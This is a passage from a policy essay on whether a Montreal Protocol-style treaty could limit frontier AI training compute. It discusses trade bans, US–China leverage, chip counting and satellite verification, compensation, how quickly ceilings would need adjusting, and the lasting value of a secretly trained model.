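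Even on the weaker account, distillation would make a limit on training compute less effective. A company that distils a model gets some of the benefit of another company's training run, but only its own run would count towards its limit. Suppliers could watch for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of questions, but a customer can spread them over many accounts. The Montreal parties didn't have this problem, because a country couldn't learn to make CFCs by buying products that contained them.

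### When the outsider is one of the two main members

A trade ban brings a state into an agreement when most of its trading partners have already joined, as in Barrett's tipping model. Neither the United States nor China could join such a group before the other, because an agreement on frontier AI without one of them would be worth little. A trade ban would therefore be a direct threat by each against the other.

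The threat would weigh more heavily on China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. This supports Goldstein and Salib's view that Washington has enough leverage to bargain for a deal. But China has been under chip controls since 2022 and has responded by building its own chip industry. The present controls also give China no way to earn relief, unlike the Montreal Protocol, which made an exception for outsiders that complied, because they depend on where a company has its headquarters and not on what it does with the chips.

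Washington could offer to lift its chip export controls if China accepted a limit on training. But the chips China received as a reward would also be its best means of breaking the agreement. CFCs sold to a party were soon used up and counted against that party's quota, but an AI chip keeps working for years, and its owner can switch it from running a permitted model to training a forbidden one.

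Trade measures are better suited to third countries. If the United States and China agreed first, and Taiwan and the Netherlands joined them, any other state would depend on the group for chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that such a coalition could work without including every state. It would ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so that their companies could not profit by undercutting rivals that paid for monitoring. Non-parties' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

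The team also describes how outsiders could weaken the coalition. Researchers might move to a non-member state, a member might secretly place a project in one, and the coalition would have to monitor every such state, which would be costly. These problems look manageable if the outsiders have few chips, at least until better methods allow dangerous training on small clusters. None of this helps get the first two members to agree.

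### Why nobody can sample the air for AI

Scientists could check reports on CFCs because the gas reached monitoring stations that no producer controlled. Training AI models leaves no comparable trace, so nobody can measure the world total from a distance. A data centre draws power and gives off heat, but it does so whether its chips are training a model or answering users.

A count of chips is the best available substitute. If inspectors know how many the factories have made, they can subtract those they have located:

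*Missing chips* = chips made − chips worn out or destroyed − chips located

*How to Catch a GPU* cites records that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however, and a million chips is a large remainder, since a million H100s in one place could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 12 days at full speed.

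Trade records can help reveal unreported server shipments, much as market sales in Japan exposed unreported catches of southern bluefin tuna. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this discrepancy consistent with smuggling.

Satellites can find large data centres. In one test, software that searched satellite images detected every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, and missed every smaller one in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. An owner trying to hide a site could probably conceal a larger one.

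How much this matters depends on the ceiling. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than 30 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling proposed, so enforcing that ceiling could rely largely on satellites. The same site could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in about 12 days. The lower ceiling may be safer if everyone obeys it, but it is far easier to break in secret.

Inspectors would then have to establish what known chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a log of its work and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The centre complies if the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run. A centre with 1,000 H100s can perform about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so inspectors could leave 3 per cent of its time unverified under a ceiling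 of 10^24 FLOP. With 100,000 H100s, they could leave only 0.03 per cent unverified under the same ceiling, but almost a third under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP.

Several methods could support such accounts. Inspectors might repeat part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. They could also allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still send text to users but could not exchange data quickly enough to be used efficiently in a larger training run.

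Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most of the methods they survey need years of research. For checks built into the hardware, the UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor sensitive sites despite deep distrust. But many AI chips may be in secret military data centres, and inspectors who can tell what a chip is doing may learn other things as well. The technology for counting chips is ready, so for now getting access to the buildings is a larger obstacle than the technology.

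### Payments and substitutes

The Multilateral Fund, which helped to bring India and China into the Montreal Protocol, paid for costs that a factory manager could calculate. Nobody can calculate what China would lose by giving up the chance to overtake the United States in AI. Money would also do little to persuade governments and companies that already spend so much. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026 alone, roughly 70 times the fund's budget for the next three years.

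Chips would be a more tempting offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. The paper uses this to argue for keeping export controls, because the sale would help Chinese developers close the gap, but the estimate also shows how much Washington has to bargain with.

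Offering rented computing power would be safer than offering chips, since the supplier could cut it off after a breach. China would probably object to depending on computing power that the United States could cut off. The parties might partly meet that objection by building and guarding a neutral data centre together, an idea the UN Scientific Advisory Board raises for verification. Both governments could use it for permitted work, and neither could remove the chips without the other noticing.

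Smaller countries would be easier to satisfy because they have less to give up. The MIRI team proposes giving them access to the members' computing clusters for useful applications, along with technical support and help paying for monitoring.

Substitutes do not carry over so well. Other chemicals could cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. Developers can often replace a large model with a smaller one too, and Stanford HAI notes that one open model matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). But if the danger comes from what a model can do, an equally able model that takes less computing to train is just as dangerous and harder to control.

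Some users have alternatives to frontier models. A hospital may need only a narrow system that reads scans, and many businesses could manage with the models they already have. These alternatives would reduce the economic cost of a limit, but they would not satisfy a company or government that wants the most capable general model to gain an advantage over its rivals.

### Are yearly meetings fast enough?

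The Montreal parties could tighten a limit for everyone within nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A treaty body could cope with this growth by limiting training compute directly, because a ceiling in FLOP stays the same however many chips exist.

Better training methods are harder to keep up with. MIRI's researchers use an estimate of a 3-fold fall each year in the computing needed for a given capability, which is at the slow end of the range Barnett cites. At the fast end, 60-fold, a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP what took 6 × 10^25 a year earlier. When the members met each year to decide on the limit, the computing needed for a given capability would have fallen by between two-thirds and 98 per cent since their last meeting.

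Governments could instead agree on a formula in advance, as ICCAT did for bluefin, and let the ceiling fall automatically by two-thirds each year. That would hold capability steady if training methods improved 3-fold a year. If methods improved 10-fold a year, the largest lawful run after two years would be equivalent to a run at 11 times the original ceiling using the original methods. ICCAT can correct its formula with surveys of the fish. Governments have no equally good measure of progress in AI training, although regular tests of new models would help.

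MIRI's plan to let officials change the ceiling at once, subject to later approval, suits the pace of AI better than a yearly vote. An objection procedure would not suit AI. When one state exempts itself from a tuna quota, the others may still have a fishery worth protecting, but if the United States or China exempted itself from a ceiling on training, the other would have little reason to keep to it. Adjustments would therefore need both governments' consent, which could delay the most important ones.

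### What one breach is worth

Cheating once on a CFC ban or a fishing quota does not make a state much better at cheating again. A company that made CFC-11 after the ban got cheaper foam, and the harm stopped growing once the gas stopped escaping. A fleet that overfishes has more to sell that year, but other states can deduct the excess from its next quota, and the stock can recover, as eastern Atlantic bluefin did.

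A forbidden AI model could keep its value long after inspectors discovered the training run. Its owner could copy it, run it on a few chips and perhaps use it to find better training methods. Barnett argues that the owner could not prove it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Deducting computing time from a state's allowance for the next year would be a poor penalty if the state already had the model it wanted.

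The advantage might still be temporary. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP and one state secretly trains a model with 10^25. If methods improve 3-fold a year, its rivals could lawfully match the model in about two years. If they improve 60-fold a year, it could take about seven months. But a treaty that restricted research to protect its ceiling would also slow the rivals' progress, so the cheater's lead would last longer.

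Optimists also doubt that a state could hide the whole project. Developers use much of their computing on experiments before the final run, and a state would have to hide those too. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them. This is a good argument while people do the research, but it becomes much weaker once AI systems can do most of it, and companies are trying to build such systems now.

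Negotiators could leave a margin for cheating by setting the ceiling well below the level they thought dangerous. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, a cheater would have to exceed a ceiling of 10^24 a hundredfold to reach it, which would give inspectors more time to detect the violation and more chips to find. But negotiators would have to choose the margin without knowing where the danger begins, and more small sites would be able to exceed a lower ceiling.
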